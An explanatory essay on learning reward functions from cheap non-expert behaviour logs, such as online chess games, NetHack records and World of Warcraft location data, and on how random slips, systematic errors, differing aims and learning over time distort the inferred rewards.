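# Cheap trajectories from non-experts, such as online gaming logs, and what goes wrong when rewards are learned from them

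## What non-expert trajectories are and why some cost almost nothing

Reward inference, usually called inverse reinforcement learning in the literature, is the attempt to work out what someone wants from a record of what they did. The result is a reward function, which gives each situation or action a number, with higher numbers for what the person wants. Most methods assume that the person is an expert at the task. But experts are scarce, and much recorded behaviour comes from people who are not especially good at the task or are not trying very hard. Online games are the obvious source of such records, but they also come from driving and remotely operated robots.

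On the last night of 2012, two people played a rated game of chess on the free website Lichess. White was rated 1,639 and Black 1,403, and neither held a chess title. Black chose the French Defence, White won, and the site raised White's rating by 5 points and lowered Black's by 8. One row of *standard chess games*, a public collection on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, contains all of this and the full list of moves.

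Someone who infers a reward from that row wants to use White's moves to work out a rule for scoring positions, including how much an extra rook, a safe king or checkmate is worth. A player who keeps giving up pawns to open lines towards the enemy king presumably values the attack more than the pawns. Nobody strictly needs to infer a reward for chess, because the rules already settle who won, but this makes it a convenient place to check whether an inferred reward is any good. The method is meant for tasks where the goal is hard to write down. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving, since few people could state exactly how they trade off the things they want on the road. *TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) describes work, mostly by researchers at the game company Electronic Arts, who want computer-controlled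 characters that behave like humans and are enjoyable to play with, which nobody has a formula for.

### Copying the player, or inferring what the player wants

A trajectory is the recorded sequence of situations s and actions a in one attempt at a task, usually written τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …). In a chess game, s₀ is the starting position and a₀ is White's first move. A policy, π(a | s), is a rule that gives the action to take, or the probability of each action, in each situation. A chess player has a policy in this sense even if they can't explain it.

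The simplest use of trajectories is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the human's move at each position in the log, without learning a reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2025) describes the usual weakness, which is that errors compound. The clone is fitted one step at a time, so a small error takes it into a situation slightly unlike those in the log, where it makes a larger error. A more basic problem with cloning a weak player is that the clone copies the blunders too.

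Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described reward inference as extracting a reward function from "observed, optimal behavior". Most methods since then guess a reward function, work out how a player with that reward would behave, compare the result with the log, adjust the guess and repeat. For example, if a real chess player castles early in eight games out of ten and the simulated player does so in only three, the method increases the weight on king safety.

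One reason to learn a reward is that a program can pursue it further than the demonstrator could. If White wants checkmate but misses it for lack of calculation, a program with the same aim and more calculation will find it. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) makes this argument, but says that existing methods don't achieve this. They look for a reward under which the demonstrations appear close to optimal, so a mediocre demonstration yields a reward that favors mediocre play. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee has a similar limit. Their program reaches performance close to the expert's, by the expert's own standard, which is useful only if the expert is good. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) mentions an early exception by Syed and Schapire, who showed that a learned policy might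 outperform the human. But as Brown and colleagues point out, that result requires someone to specify beforehand which features of a situation are good and which are bad.

The other attraction is that a reward may carry over to new situations. Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, called it "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that a slight change in the environment, such as more noise in the outcomes of actions, can make a learned policy unusable while the goal stays the same. If someone shuffles the back-rank pieces in chess, for example, a clone of an ordinary player has few relevant games to draw on, but a reward for keeping rooks and a safe king still applies.

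I would not lean on this too hard, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour.

A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, as Brown and colleagues note, because every action is then equally good. Adding ten points for entering a certain room and subtracting ten for leaving it also keeps the best route out of the building the same. But a learner might attach the ten points to opening the blue door, which led to that room in every recording. In a new building where the blue door opens back onto the same corridor, the player could then collect ten points repeatedly without ever losing them.

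*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that learned rewards cannot be guaranteed to transfer robustly in general, even when the new environment differs only slightly from the old one. However, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reported experiments in which their learned rewards held up when the environment changed. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which transfer works, chiefly demonstrations from at least two sufficiently different environments. More games played under the same rules are no substitute for a second environment, because some parts of a reward do not affect behaviour under a given set of dynamics and so cannot be learned from any number of trajectories, as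 Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) show in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

### The softmax choice model

To get from moves to a reward, a method needs an assumption about how people choose. If people always took the best action, a single blunder would rule out the true reward. The usual remedy is the softmax choice model, which assumes that people choose better actions more often, but not always:

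P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′))

Here Q(s, a), the value of action a in situation s, is the total reward to expect from taking that action and playing well afterwards. The sum runs over every action a′ open to the player, and β is the rationality parameter. Choices are uniformly random when β = 0 and approach perfection as β grows (*Human irrationality*, 2021).

Suppose a position offers two moves, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. The formula then gives the better move a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(−β)). With β = 0 the player chooses it 50% of the time, with β = 1 about 73%, and with β = 3 about 95%. Only the product of β and the gap in value matters, so a player with β = 1 also chooses the better move about 95% of the time if it is worth 3 instead of 1. Under this model, players therefore make large mistakes less often than small ones.

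Reward inference uses the formula to estimate values from choices. If a player picks one move over another 73% of the time, the product of β and the gap in value is about 1. The gap is then 1 if the learner assumes β = 1, but 0.2 if it assumes β = 5. We can't tell from the choices alone whether the player is erratic with a strong preference or steady with a weak one.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply the same formula to whole trajectories by treating a demonstration as a choice from all the trajectories the person could have produced. They justify the softmax model by noting that it follows if we assume nothing about a person except that their choices fall short of the best by some average amount. The larger the shortfall, the lower the β. The model is common in psychology and economics, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*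 (2026) still calls it the standard model of human decision-making, but notes that a fixed β represents every departure from the best choice as uniform noise.

### What makes a trajectory cheap

A trajectory costs a researcher almost nothing when the person would have done the task anyway. Online chess players, for example, want to play chess, so nobody has to recruit, train or pay them. In 2025, Lichess counted over 7 billion rated standard games played this way.

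The platform also has to record play automatically. Lichess puts its rated games in a free database. *Dungeons and Data* (Hambro, Raileanu and colleagues, 2022) takes its collection from a public server that tries to record every session of the dungeon game NetHack, whose community has long used such servers to stream and rewatch games. Sestini and colleagues say that game studios gather large volumes of play from test sessions and from players after release. In each case, the recordings already had a use before anyone tried to learn rewards from them.

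The contents of the record vary more. Ideally, it includes both the situation and the action, as a list of chess moves does. Many records include only what appeared on the screen. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives YouTube gameplay videos and sports broadcasts as examples. Cloning from such records requires an inverse dynamics model to guess which action led from one recorded situation to the next. Reward inference sometimes doesn't need this model, because a reward that depends only on situations, like the one Brown and colleagues learn, can be inferred without a record of the actions.

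Once these conditions hold, each additional trajectory costs only as much as its storage, and 1.5 million compressed NetHack games fit on a $30 drive. That price covers only the raw records, which someone still has to clean. The records often don't include any judgement of which play was good, and Sestini and colleagues consider the volumes too large to label by hand.

The hundredth paid expert demonstration costs about as much as the first, because each one takes a skilled operator's time. Villin and colleagues observe that a robotics laboratory can cheaply change an object's position, weight or friction, but not collect more demonstrations. Their paper is largely about reducing the number of demonstrations needed, and its method needs up to five times fewer than the alternatives they tested. For some tasks, even paid demonstrations may not be good. Brown and colleagues mention complex video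 games and high-frequency trading, which are hard for relative experts to do optimally, and an untrained person guiding a robot's arm through a household chore. Paying for demonstrations does give the laboratory control that it lacks with a log, since it sets the goal, picks the situations and can ask for another attempt.

The logs discussed below come from World of Warcraft, NetHack, rated chess and StarCraft II, Atari games, modern video games, drivers' routes and robots that crowd workers operate.

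### Unskilled, careless, or after something else

A non-expert is someone whose behaviour falls well short of the best known way to reach the task's goal, such as a chess player who leaves a bishop where a pawn can capture it. People fall short for different reasons, and the reason matters when learning rewards from their behaviour.

A chess player who loses a piece may lack skill. Perhaps he looked only one move ahead, and the capture came on the next. He wants to win as much as a grandmaster does, but he plans badly. *Human irrationality* models a short-sighted player as giving too little weight to the future, and an optimistic one as having wrong beliefs about what an action leads to. Beginners tend to share such faults, so many of them make the same mistake in the same direction, and more data does not remove this systematic error. The errors also may not fit the softmax model, in which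 serious mistakes are rare, because a player who cannot see a threat will miss it whether the loss is large or small.

Perhaps she knows better but was playing on her phone on a train. Careless mistakes are closer to random error, which scatters around the right action and averages out over many people or attempts. The softmax model fits this case best, with a low β.

The player may also not have been trying to win. He may have been testing an odd opening or letting his daughter win. He may have played perfectly by his own standard, in which case an accurate inference would recover a reward that has little to do with winning. Hambro and colleagues note that some people in human game records play for fun or discovery. Such cases are not rare in free data. The records are cheap because people play for their own reasons, but the records don't include those reasons.

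Beliaev and Pedarsani build part of this distinction into their model. Each demonstrator has a personal β, which covers carelessness as noise in their choices, and a personal deviation ε, which covers a different aim by having them act on the reward r + ε instead of the true r. Lack of skill doesn't clearly fit either parameter, because a player who wrongly believes that bishops are worthless and a player who enjoys giving them away would have the same ε.

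Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, do not model why demonstrators act suboptimally. Their method needs only an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short under the true reward, and it keeps every reward function consistent with all the limits. A supervisor who has watched a robot operator work could probably supply such a limit. For a stranger on a game server, it would be a guess, and a limit loose enough to cover people who are not trying to win would exclude very few reward functions.

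## How a weak player's moves distort an inferred reward

When people choose differently from how a reward inference method assumes they do, the method attributes the difference to their preferences. Researchers call the mismatch between assumed and actual choices misspecification.

Weak players distort an inferred reward through random slips, systematic errors and different aims. They also never reach certain situations, and their skill changes as they practise, so their play at the end of a log may not match their play at the beginning.

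Suppose players choose between two chess moves, one that wins a pawn and one that does nothing, so the gap in value is 1. Under the softmax choice model, a learner can estimate only the product of this gap and the rationality parameter β from the players' choices, so a learner that assumes too high a β infers too small a gap.

A wrong guess for β does little harm on its own. If β is the same for all players and positions, the wrong guess shrinks or stretches every gap in the inferred reward by the same factor, and a program that maximizes the resulting reward still makes the same choices. Worse distortions come from errors that differ between players or positions.

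### Random error

The softmax formula looks arbitrary, but it follows from a simple account of how people slip. Huo, Wang and Xu (2023), in *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning*, assume that a demonstrator misjudges the reward for each action by a random amount and then picks the action that looks best. The perceived value of action a is then roughly

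Q*(s, a) + b · ε(a)

where Q* is the true value, ε(a) is the misjudgement and b sets its size. They draw ε(a) from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that statisticians use for the largest of many random quantities. The difference between two independent Gumbel errors follows a logistic curve, so the player picks the better of two moves with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−gap / b))

This is the softmax formula with β = 1/b, and the result holds for any number of moves. A player with b = 1/3 (β = 3) takes the pawn 95.3% of the time.

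The derivation assumes that a player's errors in judging different moves are independent and that he makes new errors at every choice, so the errors average out. A player who overrates knights on every turn of every game violates this assumption, and his error remains in the inferred reward.

Choices pooled from several players can fail to fit the formula even if each player's own choices fit it. Suppose that half the choices come from experts, who take the pawn 95.3% of the time, and half from guessers, who take it 50% of the time. Together they take it 72.6% of the time, which corresponds to a product of 0.98. This is lower than 1.5, the average of the experts' product of 3 and the guessers' product of 0, because the experts are already close to 100%, where even a large change in β barely changes the percentage.

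The loss of scale matters because it varies from position to position. In a second position, the better move saves a bishop, which chess players usually count as worth three pawns.

| | Better move wins a pawn (true gap 1) | Better move saves a bishop (true gap 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Experts choose it | 95.3% | 99.99% |
| Guessers choose it | 50% | 50% |
| Pooled log | 72.6% | 75.0% |
| Fitted product | 0.98 | 1.10 |

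The experts almost never lose the bishop, but the guessers lose it half the time, so a quarter of the pooled choices lose it. Even the most serious blunder would make up at least a quarter of the choices in this log, so the fitted product can't rise above about 1.1. The bishop therefore looks worth 1.13 pawns, and a program that maximized this reward would give up a bishop to save two pawns.

A similar distortion can occur within one person's games. Suppose a player is careful in the opening (β = 3) but short of time in the endgame (β = 1). A learner that assumes β = 3 throughout would estimate a pawn's value as 1 in the opening and 0.33 in the endgame, although chess players generally think pawns matter more in the endgame. Giving each demonstrator a personal β, as Beliaev and Pedarsani do, would separate experts from players who guess, but it would not correct this error because the player's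 β changes during the game.

### Systematic error

Now suppose the second move is a trap that captures a pawn at once but loses two pawns' worth of material a few moves later, so the quiet move is still better by 1. Novices see the free pawn but miss the later loss, so they choose the quiet move only 30% of the time. The fitted product is −0.85. A learner that assumes β = 1 infers that falling into the trap is worth 0.85 more than avoiding it.

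More data from novices increases the learner's confidence in the wrong answer. After 100 choices, the 30% is uncertain by about five percentage points either way. After a million, the uncertainty has almost gone, but the inferred gap still has the wrong sign. Experts can correct this, but if they choose the quiet move 95.3% of the time, the inferred gap stays negative until they supply about 31% of the choices. When they supply half, the product is 0.52, compared with 3 from experts alone. A log drawn from the general public may contain a far smaller share of experts.

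Novices may also overlook a move. A beginner who has never heard of en passant, a special pawn capture, will never play it. If the reward-learning algorithm assumes she considered and rejected it, it will infer that she dislikes capturing this way. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies what happens when the algorithm is wrong about the options a person had. In one of its examples, a shopper can't judge a cheaper package on its merits and buys the flashy one, so a robot learns that she values flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot takes the person's choice to be the best available when it was the worst under the true reward, and moves towards the opposite of what the person wants. Some wrong assumptions about the options do less harm than others, so a designer who isn't sure what players considered may be able to choose a safer one.

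The best evidence on how much damage systematic errors do comes from simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's true reward, which makes inferences about it hard to check. *Human irrationality* simulates humans with a known reward and a known fault, such as short-sightedness or optimism. It compares a learner that knows the fault with one that assumes softmax choice with β = 10. The second learner ends up with a worse estimate of the reward than its initial guess, before it saw any behaviour.

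In one case, a simulated human on a small grid can walk to a reward at the top or one at the bottom. It plans at most four steps ahead, so it considers only the bottom reward and goes there. A learner that assumes the human weighed both rewards and made a softmax choice between them infers that the bottom one can't be much smaller than the top one.

A rough account of the fault was often enough to avoid this. In many cases, a learner that knew the type of fault but not its strength did better than one that assumed softmax choice. So did a learner that confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a fixed planning horizon and a steep discount on later rewards. This suggests that a designer using a log of beginners' games should work out what beginners typically get wrong before trying to find the exact value of β.

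### Different aims, and why the moves can't reveal them

Suppose instead that nobody blunders. Seventy percent of the players want the pawn and take it 95.3% of the time. The other 30% care more about open positions than pawns, and they decline it 95.3% of the time. Over the whole log, players take the pawn 68% of the time, which gives a product of 0.76. A learner would conclude that players like pawns a little, or that they like them a lot and are careless, but neither description fits any player in the log. If the two groups were the same size, the product would be zero, as if nobody cared about the pawn.

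*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) mentions the general problem that reward learning does not specify whose reward to learn or how to combine different people's values. If the log identifies its players, fitting a separate reward to each would keep the two groups apart, but it would not help with the trap. Novices choose the quiet move 30% of the time because they miss what follows. Strong players who see the whole line and enjoy the complications might choose it just as often, so the moves would look the same even though the strong players wanted the outcome and the novices regret it.

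Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observation can determine a person's reward without further assumptions. They split behaviour into a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and short-sightedness. An observer sees only π, and any reward is compatible with any policy, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces π.

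They then construct pairs of planner and reward that fit the behaviour perfectly but are useless. Applied to an ordinary chess player, these are:

- He wants nothing, and his planner produces these moves whatever the reward is.
- He receives a reward of 1 for exactly the moves he makes and 0 for any other, and his planner takes the largest immediate reward. On this account, he has never made a mistake.
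- He receives −1 for exactly the moves he makes, and his planner always takes the smallest immediate reward.

Reversing both the reward and the planner in any sensible account of a player gives another account that fits his moves equally well. If the first account is that he wants to win and plays fairly well, the second is that he wants to lose and is very bad at it. Watching him in other games doesn't rule out the second account, because the reversed planner would fit those games too. This ambiguity is therefore harder to resolve than the usual ambiguity in reward inference, some of which goes away when the learner sees optimal play in enough different environments.

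Acting on such an inference could have severe consequences. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem about corrupted rewards to show that, whatever a program does, some reward that fits the observed behaviour makes the program's loss at least half the largest loss any policy could suffer.

A learner can't pick out the sensible account by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the player's policy. The useless pairs contain hardly anything else, so they are among the shortest possible. A sensible account needs more information, such as how strongly each bias affects this player in each situation. Its mirror image adds only two minus signs, so simplicity doesn't rule that out either.

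Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that sensible accounts are complicated. They support this with evidence that people disagree about what is rational and that the same person's view can change. Their measure of simplicity also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a contrived language in which the sensible account is the shortest.

In practice, nobody thinks that ordinary chess players are trying to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about what others want and how they plan. They call these normative assumptions. The important question for reward inference is how few of them are enough.

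One option is to assume what kinds of mistakes the player makes. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, Evans and colleagues inferred specific biases, such as short-sighted planning and a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, together with the person's preferences. A second option is to learn a model of how the player plans from tasks where the reward is known, then use it where the reward is unknown. A third is to start with a planning model close to softmax choice and adjust it until it fits the behaviour.

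Shah and colleagues tried the second and third options in 2019. Hong and colleagues report that Shah's team concluded that learning people's biases without prior knowledge is difficult. The team's method did only slightly better than assuming softmax choice. *Human irrationality* reports that they attributed this to their neural network being brittle compared with exact planning. So a solution is possible in theory, but there is little evidence that it works well.

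The rules of a game define who won, so a researcher can take winning as the reward, learn from thousands of games how beginners go wrong, and apply the result to a task whose reward is unknown. This only works if the players were trying to win. If the data include someone who was letting his daughter win, the researcher's model will include his deliberately bad moves as mistakes. The researcher therefore has to decide which players to count, and can't do that from the moves alone.

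### Situations that weak players never reach

A log contains evidence only about the situations in it. For example, an extra pawn is often not enough to win a chess endgame where each side has one bishop and the bishops stand on opposite colours. If beginners' games end in checkmate before such endgames arise, their log contains no evidence of this.

How the learner handles positions missing from the log depends on the form of the reward. If the reward has a separate number for every position, the numbers for the missing positions stay undetermined. But if it is built from features, such as the number of extra pawns, the learner extrapolates, so a pawn keeps the value it had in the middle of beginners' games. Extrapolation is in some ways more dangerous, because it produces a definite number that the log can't be used to check.

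This matters more for reward inference than for behavioural cloning. A clone of a beginner mostly stays in positions that beginners reach, while a program that pursues the inferred reward with more skill will go beyond them. Hong and colleagues measure the error in the reward itself and give no guarantees about how well a program will perform with it, because some environments amplify even a small difference between the inferred reward and the true one.

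Games by stronger players can fill these gaps, and so can games that start weak players from positions they would not reach by themselves, but more ordinary games by the same players don't. A researcher with a free log usually can't request the games that would help.

### Players who improve during the log

A beginner can improve over a year of play. Suppose she avoids the trap 30% of the time in the first half of her games and 95.3% in the second half. Pooling all her games gives a product of 0.52, the same as for an even mixture of novices and experts. If she instead improves after 100 of 10,000 games, the product is 2.87, close to the 3 that her later games alone would give. Early mistakes therefore matter more when people learn slowly or quit early, and they make up most of a log of players who gave up after twenty games.

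*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* treats this problem mathematically. An observer tries to infer the reward from a growing log of moves by someone who starts out playing badly and improves. What the observer can infer depends on how that person learns.

The weaker assumption is that the player is a no-regret learner, meaning that their average loss per move, compared with the best policy, shrinks towards zero. When the player repeatedly chooses between the same moves, the observer can then find the best one by simply guessing each time that it is the player's latest choice. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from following these guesses is at most 1 more than the player's own.

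Someone who takes the pawn every time is a no-regret learner whether the pawn is worth 1 or nothing, since taking a worthless pawn loses her nothing. No method can use her moves to tell these cases apart, however long the log is. If a player learns quickly and then stops making mistakes, her log gives good evidence of which move is best but almost none of how much better it is.

The stronger assumption is that the player chooses by the softmax rule with a fixed β, and that her estimates of the moves' values approach the true ones. She then keeps making occasional mistakes, and an observer can use their frequency to estimate the gaps between the moves' values. The observer counts how often she chose each move, takes the logarithm of each count, divides by β and compares the results. The error comes from the limited number of choices and from her early misjudgements. If her total misjudgement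 grows like the square root of the number of choices, a record a hundred times longer cuts the average error to roughly a tenth.

I would hesitate to apply this as it stands to a game log. The observer has to know β. The guarantee for a position begins only after the player has tried every available action there at least once, and it weakens in proportion to the rarity of the least common action. A chess position often has about thirty legal moves, most of which hardly anyone plays. The assumption that the player's estimates approach the truth also excludes a club player who stopped improving ten years ago and still falls for the same trap.

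The work is mainly theoretical, but Hong and colleagues also simulated players who were still learning Lunar Lander, a simple game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They trained a program to play well and used copies from earlier in its training as demonstrators. The unknown part of the reward was the pad's horizontal position. The error in the inferred position was smaller when the demonstrator's behaviour was closer to the good play that the reward-learning method assumed.

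### How wrong the assumed model can be

In all these examples, people choose differently from the way the learner assumes. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) gives a general test for when this difference is harmless. Let f be the learner's assumed model of how a reward produces behaviour, and let g be the way people really choose. The learner sees g(R*), the behaviour that the true reward R* produces, and finds a reward R with f(R) = g(R*). The assumed model is robust to the difference if every such R is equivalent to R*.

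Two rewards can be called equivalent if they have the same best policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order. Rewards that meet the stricter definition can differ only by three harmless changes: multiplying all rewards by a positive number, adding reward for entering a situation and subtracting it again for leaving, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward.

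Under their central lemma, a learner's wrong model is safe, or robust, if the real behaviour looks exactly as the model would predict for a harmlessly changed reward. A wrong but constant β passes, because it only rescales the reward. The trap fails even the weaker test, because multiplying the reward by a positive number cannot turn a preference for the quiet move into a preference for the trap. The pooled log of experts and guessers passes the weaker test but fails the stricter one, because it leaves the better move in each position unchanged but ranks the loss of two pawns below the loss of a bishop.

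Skalse and Abate describe what a method learns from unlimited data, so a model that fails their test will still fail however many trajectories the log contains.

The test is also very strict, since a reward either is equivalent to the true one or isn't. Human behaviour is too complicated for any model to be exactly right, so it would be useful to know whether a nearly right model gives a nearly right reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) examines this question, including cases where the observed policy is slightly off or the model has the wrong parameters. Hong and colleagues had earlier given two answers.

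Their first answer is discouraging. For any log of continuous actions, such as steering angles, they can construct a human who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. This human hugely overvalues the exact actions in the log, but only if the reward is of one particular kind. Those actions are then strong evidence for that kind of reward, but a learner that doesn't know about this tendency misses the evidence. Hong and colleagues doubt that real people are like this, and it is hard to see why they would be.

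Their second answer rules out such quirks. It assumes, roughly, that making an option more rewarding never turns people away from it. Someone who prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that breaks this assumption, so it doesn't always hold. Where it does, the expected squared error in the reward's parameters is at most

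(2 / c) × D

where c measures how strongly the assumption holds. D is the average divergence between people's real choices and the model's predictions, over the situations that people visit. If the model predicts that players take the pawn 95.3% of the time and they take it 73% of the time, D is about 0.28. If it makes the same prediction about the quiet move and novices choose it 30% of the time, D is about 1.54. A better model of the player therefore lowers the limit on the error.

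The limit may still be too high to be useful. Hong and colleagues also bound D for short-sighted players, in terms of how much weight a player gives to a reward one step later. If there are two actions, rewards are no larger than 1, the right weight is 0.99 and the player's is 0.9, their formula guarantees only that D is at most 360. The actual D may be smaller, so the guarantee gives very little idea of how large the error will be.

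Ten human demonstrators, drawn from colleagues at Berkeley, also played Lunar Lander. Most did not allow properly for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways, especially when the landing pad was away from the middle. This error is systematic, so a learner that took the crash sites for the target would place the pad too near the centre.

Hong and colleagues pooled the ten people's trajectories, trained a clone on them and treated the clone as the true human. They then gave the learner a series of models, starting with near-perfect play and mixing in more and more of the clone. The error in the pad's inferred position fell as the models came closer to the clone, and the researchers saw no case where a small mismatch caused a large error.

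This result is encouraging, but the experiment tested an easy version of the problem. The reward was a single number, and the better models were better because they contained more of the right answer, which nobody has for a real log. The experiment also pooled ten people into one clone, which removed the differences between players that cause so much trouble in the pawn and bishop example.

### What mistakes reveal that perfect play hides

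A reward learner needs to know how much better one move is than another, and perfect play doesn't show this. Perfect players win the pawn and save the bishop every time, so their games show only which moves are better. An imperfect player who follows the softmax rule misses the pawn more often than they lose the bishop, which shows that the bishop is worth more.

*Human irrationality* extends this to other faults. It simulates flawed humans in small random environments with 64 possible rewards, and gives the learner a correct model of each flaw. With enough data, every flaw except a distorted sense of gains and losses had some setting at which the learner inferred the reward better than it could from perfect play. The learner did best with moderately optimistic humans.

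Their driving example shows how planning less far ahead can reveal more about a driver's reward. A simulated driver had one of four rewards, which differed in how much speed mattered. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whichever reward they had, so the learner found out almost nothing. Drivers who planned three steps ahead merged if speed mattered little, but left the road to overtake if it mattered a lot. This difference gave the learner about as much information as ruling out two of the four rewards.

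Flawed players were more informative than perfect ones only when the flaw was known precisely, though a rough model of it was often enough to beat the softmax assumption. The humans were all simulated, and a real beginner has several faults at once, some of which nobody has described.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) get information from weaker players without modelling their faults. They assume that the log contains one optimal expert and other players whose shortfall has a known upper limit. If the expert always takes an offered pawn, taking it must be worth at least as much as declining it, but could be worth far more. Suppose another player always declines it, and her coach knows that her play is worth at most 0.2 less than the expert's. Then taking the pawn can be worth at most 0.2 more than declining it. If she declines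 it half the time, the limit is 0.4.

A weaker player is most useful here if she plays very differently from the expert and does almost as well. A beginner who does much worse adds little, because the limit on how much worse she does is too loose to rule out many rewards. Someone who plays exactly like the expert adds nothing. Using weaker players also requires more data, since the learner has to estimate how often each of them makes each move, and erratic play takes more data to estimate.

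Poiani and colleagues prove these results but do not test them on players. Their example is a racing team with professionals, test drivers and young drivers in training, where someone could plausibly set a limit on how far each driver falls short of the best. Public game logs rarely come with such limits. Kim and colleagues' method has the same difficulty.

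## World of Warcraft: motives read from location logs

World of Warcraft is an online role-playing game in which thousands of people share a virtual world. They complete tasks called quests, fight monsters or each other, and join clubs called guilds. Nobody wins the game overall, so its logs contain no final result that would show what a player wanted. In *Beyond Winning and Losing*, Wang, Sun and Zheng (2018) tried to infer real players' motives from their movements. They concluded that the desire to advance through the game's levels makes up 40% of the average player's motivation.

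### A log collected by one character

The log took little effort to collect. Lee, Chen and colleagues kept a single character online on a Taiwanese server from January 2006 to January 2009 (*World of Warcraft Avatar History Dataset*, 2011). Every ten minutes, a script ran the game's "who" command, which lets any player list the characters online. The server returns at most 50 names per query, so the script split its queries by race, profession and level. The script recorded 91,065 characters, although Wang and colleagues describe the data as covering over 70,000 players. The command lists only characters in the user's own faction, so the log covers only the Horde, one of the game's two factions.

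Each log entry gives a character's guild, level, race, profession and location (one of 229 zones). It doesn't show what the character did there, with whom, or how well. Lee and colleagues mainly wanted to study playing time, which helps game companies plan their servers. Wang and colleagues had to treat the choice of zone as the action, so that every ten minutes a player chooses to stay or move to another zone.

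Players can enter and leave a zone between two samples. In *A Measurement Study of Virtual Populations in Massively Multiplayer Online Games*, Pittman and GauthierDickey (2007) tracked a sample of players on another server every 30 seconds. More than half spent less than 15 minutes in a zone, and half of all sessions lasted ten minutes or less. With samples ten minutes apart, a six-minute visit has a 40% chance of going unrecorded.

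A player can also have several characters. Suznjevic and Matijasevic (2010) note in *Why MMORPG players do what they do* that people often use extra characters to store and trade goods. In the log, such a character looks like a separate player with little wish to advance.

### Five motives and a linear program

Wang and colleagues started from ten motives that the researcher Nick Yee had identified in surveys of online players. They kept five that they could calculate from the log.

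| Motive | Measure | Inferred weight |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Speed of gaining levels, divided by the average speed in the whole log | 0.40 |
| Competition | Visits to battlegrounds and arenas, where players fight each other | 0.10 |
| Relationship | Time spent in the current guild | 0.21 |
| Teamwork | Recent visits to battlegrounds, arenas, dungeons, raids or zones held by the other faction | 0.16 |
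| Escapism | Length of the recent session, combined with the number of days played in a row | 0.12 |

For each motive i, the first step estimates Qⁱ(s, a), the value of choosing zone a in situation s to a player who cares only about that motive. The estimates come from Q-learning, which goes through the recorded steps and repeatedly moves each estimate towards

fⁱ + γ · max Qⁱ(s′, a′)

Here fⁱ is the reward at that step, s′ is the next situation, and γ discounts later rewards. The maximum is over the zones a′ available next. A neural network stores the estimates. Q-learning can use recorded steps in any order, so the method doesn't need a simulator of the game, which outside researchers rarely have.

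The second step finds the weights. Wang and colleagues assume that a zone's total value is the weighted sum φ₁Q¹ + … + φ₅Q⁵ and that players choose the zone where this total is highest. Real choices don't all fit, so each one gets a slack variable ξ, which measures how far the chosen zone falls short of the best alternative. A linear program, a kind of optimization problem that computers solve quickly, then finds the weights that

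minimize Σ ξ(s, a), subject to Σᵢ φᵢ · [Qⁱ(s, a) − Qⁱ(s, a′)] ≥ −ξ(s, a)

for every recorded choice a and every alternative a′. Neither the slacks nor the weights can be negative, and the weights sum to 1. The published ones sum to 0.99 because of rounding.

The weighted sum is an approximation. Q¹ is the value if the player spends all her later time on levelling, and Q² is the value if she spends it all on fighting other players, so the sum counts the same hours more than once. Wang and colleagues relearn the values from the combined reward before they predict behaviour. This corrects the predictions, but the weights still come from the approximation.

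### Preference or ignorance

Suppose there are only two motives, advancement with weight w and teamwork with weight 1 − w. A player can go to a quest area, worth 3 in advancement and 1 in teamwork, or to a dungeon, worth 1 in advancement and 2 in teamwork. The weighted total is 1 + 2w for the quest area and 2 − w for the dungeon. If she always goes to the dungeon, her choices need no slack as long as w is at most 1/3, so the inferred weight on teamwork is at least twice the weight on advancement. But she may want to level up quickly and not know that the quest area is faster. Her choices would then be the same, and so would the inferred weights.

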